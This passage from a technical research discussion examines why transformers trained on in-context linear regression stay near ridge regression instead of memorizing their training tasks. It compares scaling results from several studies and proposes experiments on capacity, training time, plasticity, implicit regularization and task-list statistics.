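The two claims also rest on different numbers of tasks and amounts of training. The runs that Wurgaft and colleagues cite against the claim by Raventós and colleagues used 12.8 million sequences and at most 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model on 80 times as much data, and their claim concerns 4,096 tasks or more. With 512 tasks, that small model is below its threshold and turns towards dMMSE. The appendix therefore shows that distance to ridge can mislead, but not that networks memorize in the range where the original claim applies. Wurgaft and colleagues extrapolate from the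 rising curves that all their networks would probably turn away from ridge eventually.

Some of the evidence for the original claim is harder to dismiss. Above the threshold, the small model closely matches a network trained on unlimited tasks, so $p$ can't be large, though it could be a few percent. Raventós and colleagues also write that more data makes networks behave more like ridge "at the expense of higher training loss". If the training loss rises with more data, the distance to dMMSE grows while the distance to ridge shrinks, so $p$ must be falling. If they mean only that the loss stays above that of dMMSE, $p$ could still be rising. Calculating $p$ would settle the matter for these runs.

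### Two scaling results for two events

Raventós and colleagues found that the step of closest approach to ridge grows as $M^{0.47}$ in regression with up to 1,024 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the halfway time grows faster than $M$ in the urn problem with up to 512 urns. Both results could hold for the same network because the two times mark different stages of the shift. The closest approach occurs when $p^2V$ starts to grow faster than $e^2$ shrinks, which can happen when $p$ is only a few percent, while the halfway time is when $p$ reaches 0.5.

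For example, suppose a network with 64 tasks is closest to ridge at step 5,000 and halfway to dMMSE at step 20,000, and that the first time grows as $M^{0.5}$ and the second as $M^{1.5}$. With 1,024 tasks, the network would be closest to ridge at step 20,000 and halfway to dMMSE at step 1.28 million. In a run of 150,000 steps, it would get closest to ridge early and then move very little. The networks of Carroll and colleagues with 362 to 724 tasks behave much like this.

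The learning-rate schedule may also explain why the power law breaks above 1,024 tasks. In the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues, the rate was falling for most of training. A falling rate reduces the error caused by gradient noise, so $e^2$ can keep shrinking until the last step. If memorization is slow enough, the distance to ridge will be lowest at the end of the run even though $p$ is rising. Repeating these runs with a constant rate would test this. If the minimum moves back to the middle of the run, the schedule caused the break.

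It is harder to fit both scaling results into the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. In that formula, the step at which $p$ reaches 1%, divided by the halfway time, is about

$$\left(1-\frac{4.6}{\Delta C}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, this is 0.29 when the complexity gap $\Delta C$ is 10, and 0.78 when it is 40. The start and the midpoint of the shift should therefore move closer together, in relative terms, as the list of tasks grows. If they moved apart in regression runs, the formula would have the wrong shape, unless networks also turned away from ridge at smaller values of $p$ as the list grew. Nobody has reported both the start and the midpoint for the same set of regression runs.

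### Too little capacity

A network can switch from ridge only to a solution it can represent. Carroll and colleagues note that this solution must also approximate dMMSE well enough to have a lower loss than ridge. Dividing the number of weights by the $M\times D$ numbers in the task list at the threshold gives a rough indication of whether storage is the limit.

| Network | Weights | Numbers in the list at the threshold | Weights per number |
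|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64, $D=8$ | 0.2 million | 23,000 | 8.5 |
| 8 layers, width 128, $D=8$ | 1.6 million | 185,000 | 8.5 |
| 12 layers, width 256, $D=8$ | 9.4 million | 131,000 | 72 |
| 12 layers, width 256, $D=32$ | 9.4 million | 2.1 million | 4.5 |
| 2 layers, width 512, $D=8$ | 2.65 million | 2,400 | 1,100 |

The first four rows describe networks from Raventós and colleagues, with weight counts estimated from depth and width. In three of these, storage could plausibly matter, because the same weights must also carry out the regression. The 12-layer network with $D=8$ has many more weights per number, yet the threshold does not rise.

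A storage limit is very unlikely to explain the threshold in Carroll and colleagues' two-layer network, which has more than 1,000 weights for every number in the list of training tasks. They also trained a version a quarter as wide, with about one sixteenth of the weights, and its threshold was only slightly lower.

Depth might limit this network more than storage capacity does. To use stored tasks, a network must compare the examples with every task and turn the result into a prediction, and two layers may do this poorly when there are many tasks. In the Markov-chain problem, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that the main limit was in the layers that turn a task vector into predictions.

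Limited capacity should still allow partial memorization. A network without room for 1,000 tasks could lower its training loss by storing 200 of them and using ridge regression for the rest. In the Markov-chain experiments, the share of memorized chains declined gradually as the number of chains rose above about 256. Measuring the loss on each training task separately could show whether the same pattern occurs in regression.

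A more direct experiment would start from a network that has memorized 128 tasks and lengthen its task list in small steps to 512. The nested lists of Carroll and colleagues would suit this. If the network memorized all 512 tasks, that would show its architecture can represent such a solution, so limited capacity could not explain why ordinary training with 512 tasks ends near ridge.

### Too little training

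Carroll and colleagues object to this explanation because the critical times near the threshold are not close to the end of training. With 256 and 362 tasks, the critical times fall just before step 30,000 of 150,000. This rules out a shift that starts too late, but the shift could still start early enough and then proceed very slowly. The network trained on 256 tasks was still between the two solutions 120,000 steps after its critical time, and its loss was still falling.

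At the threshold of Carroll and colleagues, the losses of ridge and dMMSE still differ considerably. Each early example gives up to about three bits of information about the task, so about four examples are enough to identify one of 362 tasks. At that point, ridge still has no information about half of the eight directions. After four, five, six and seven examples, its squared error exceeds that of dMMSE by about 4, 3, 2 and 1. Averaged over all 16 positions, this adds about 0.6 to the loss, or five times the noise variance. Although a vanishing loss gap would make the halfway time of Wurgaft and colleagues approach infinity, this gap is too large to explain why these networks stay near ridge.

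In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the halfway time is finite for every finite list with a positive loss gap, so the threshold is only a practical limit. The Markov-chain results suggest a real limit instead, because the time before memorization appears to become infinite at about 7,000 chains. The two cases differ in how fast the time grows just below the limit. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 tasks multiplies the time by 2.25 if it grows as $M^2$, but by 9 if it grows as $(7000-M)^{-2}$. Going from 6,000 to 6,500 multiplies it by 1.17 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

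Regression runs at several closely spaced values of $M$ below the threshold could therefore distinguish a long delay from a real limit. A run above the threshold can only show that memorization has not happened yet. Another test would be to fit the formula to runs with up to 128 tasks, use it to predict the halfway times for 182, 256 and 362 tasks, and then train networks on those numbers of tasks long enough to check the predictions.

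### Loss of plasticity

The weights may also become harder to change as training goes on. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training may resemble Bayesian model selection for an early period, after which the network develops more slowly or resists further change. Their evidence is that, near the threshold, the critical time roughly coincides with the general decline in the estimated learning coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues linked such a decline to a collapse of weights, which could make it difficult for the network to form a new solution.

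The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving slowly at the end, so they had not lost all ability to change, though they may have changed more slowly than they would have earlier. The coincidence in timing does not show which came first, because training may simply put little pressure on a network to change once it has settled into ridge.

One way to test for loss of plasticity would be to train a network on unlimited tasks and then switch it to a list of 64. Ordinary training with 64 tasks leads to dMMSE within 150,000 steps, so the network can memorize a list of this size. One copy could switch at step 50,000, when the learning rate has reached its final value, and another at step 150,000. If the copy that switches later stays near ridge for much longer, loss of plasticity is probably the cause, but if both memorize the list equally fast, it is not.

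### Training that does not follow the posterior

Saying that gradient training is not Bayesian only restates the problem unless we also explain how it differs from Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that understanding the true principles of training may naturally explain why transience ends.

The weight-decay experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest one specific difference. In Bayesian inference, the prior has a fixed strength, so enough data will outweigh it. Weight decay acts at every training step, so its influence does not fade as the network sees more data. If $c$ is the strength of such a penalty and $\Delta R$ is the extra penalty that dMMSE incurs over ridge, training favours dMMSE only when

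$$\Delta L(M)>c\,\Delta R(M).$$

The loss gap $\Delta L$ shrinks as $M$ grows, and $\Delta R$ probably increases because the network must store more tasks. Above some $M$, training would then favor ridge no matter how long it ran, so the threshold would not be an effect of limited training time.

Carroll and colleagues found a threshold without using an explicit penalty, so any penalty in their runs would have to be implicit. Gradient noise is one candidate, since it can push weights out of solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. The strength of this noise depends on the learning rate and the batch size, but when Raventós and colleagues varied the batch size and kept the total amount of data the same, the model's final behaviour did not change. This counts against gradient noise, although the learning rate fell during training, which may have removed any differences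 by the end.

Once the network with the gradually lengthened list had memorized 512 tasks, one could also fix the list and continue ordinary training. If the network returned to ridge while its training loss rose, training would be favouring ridge despite the loss, which too little training could not explain. If it stayed at dMMSE, both solutions would be stable over the length of the run, and the outcome would depend on where training started. This would also differ from Bayesian inference, because a Bayesian posterior depends only on the data and the prior.

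### Weaker statistics in a longer list

According to Turnbull and Simon, a longer list of tasks has weaker skewness and excess kurtosis, which gives a network less to learn from. In their kernel model, learning such a statistic reduces the loss in proportion to the statistic's square. Going from 128 to 512 tasks roughly halves these statistics, so it would cut the benefit of the first steps away from ridge to about a quarter. Such small early gains would explain why networks stay near ridge at 362 tasks, despite the large loss gap between ridge and dMMSE.

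This explanation has the most direct experimental support. Transformers stayed near ridge on a list without skewness or kurtosis but memorized an ordinary list with the same number of tasks, so a simple storage limit cannot account for the difference.

Turnbull and Simon emphasize resemblance to a Gaussian, but the Laplace experiment of Raventós and colleagues suggests that the relevant quantity is probably how closely the list of training tasks resembles the distribution it came from. Laplace tasks have strong kurtosis at every $M$, yet the threshold fell in the same range as for Gaussian tasks. A network can learn this kurtosis and still predict well on new Laplace tasks, because they share it. Only the chance differences between the list and the Laplace distribution are specific to the training tasks, and those shrink as the list grows.

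Weaker statistics would only slow memorization, because any finite list of tasks differs in some higher cumulant from the distribution it was drawn from. This account therefore explains why memorization might need so much training, and the Bayesian prediction could still hold in the long run.

One could test this explanation against the others by adjusting a list of 1,024 tasks until its third and fourth cumulants are as large as those of a typical list of 64, while keeping the mean at zero and the covariance at the identity. If the size of the list matters, the network should stay near ridge as long as it does with an ordinary list of 1,024. If the cumulants matter, it should begin to leave ridge about as early as a network trained on 64 tasks. It might then stop after learning the added skewness and kurtosis, so the experimenter would also have to measure whether it continues toward dMMSE.
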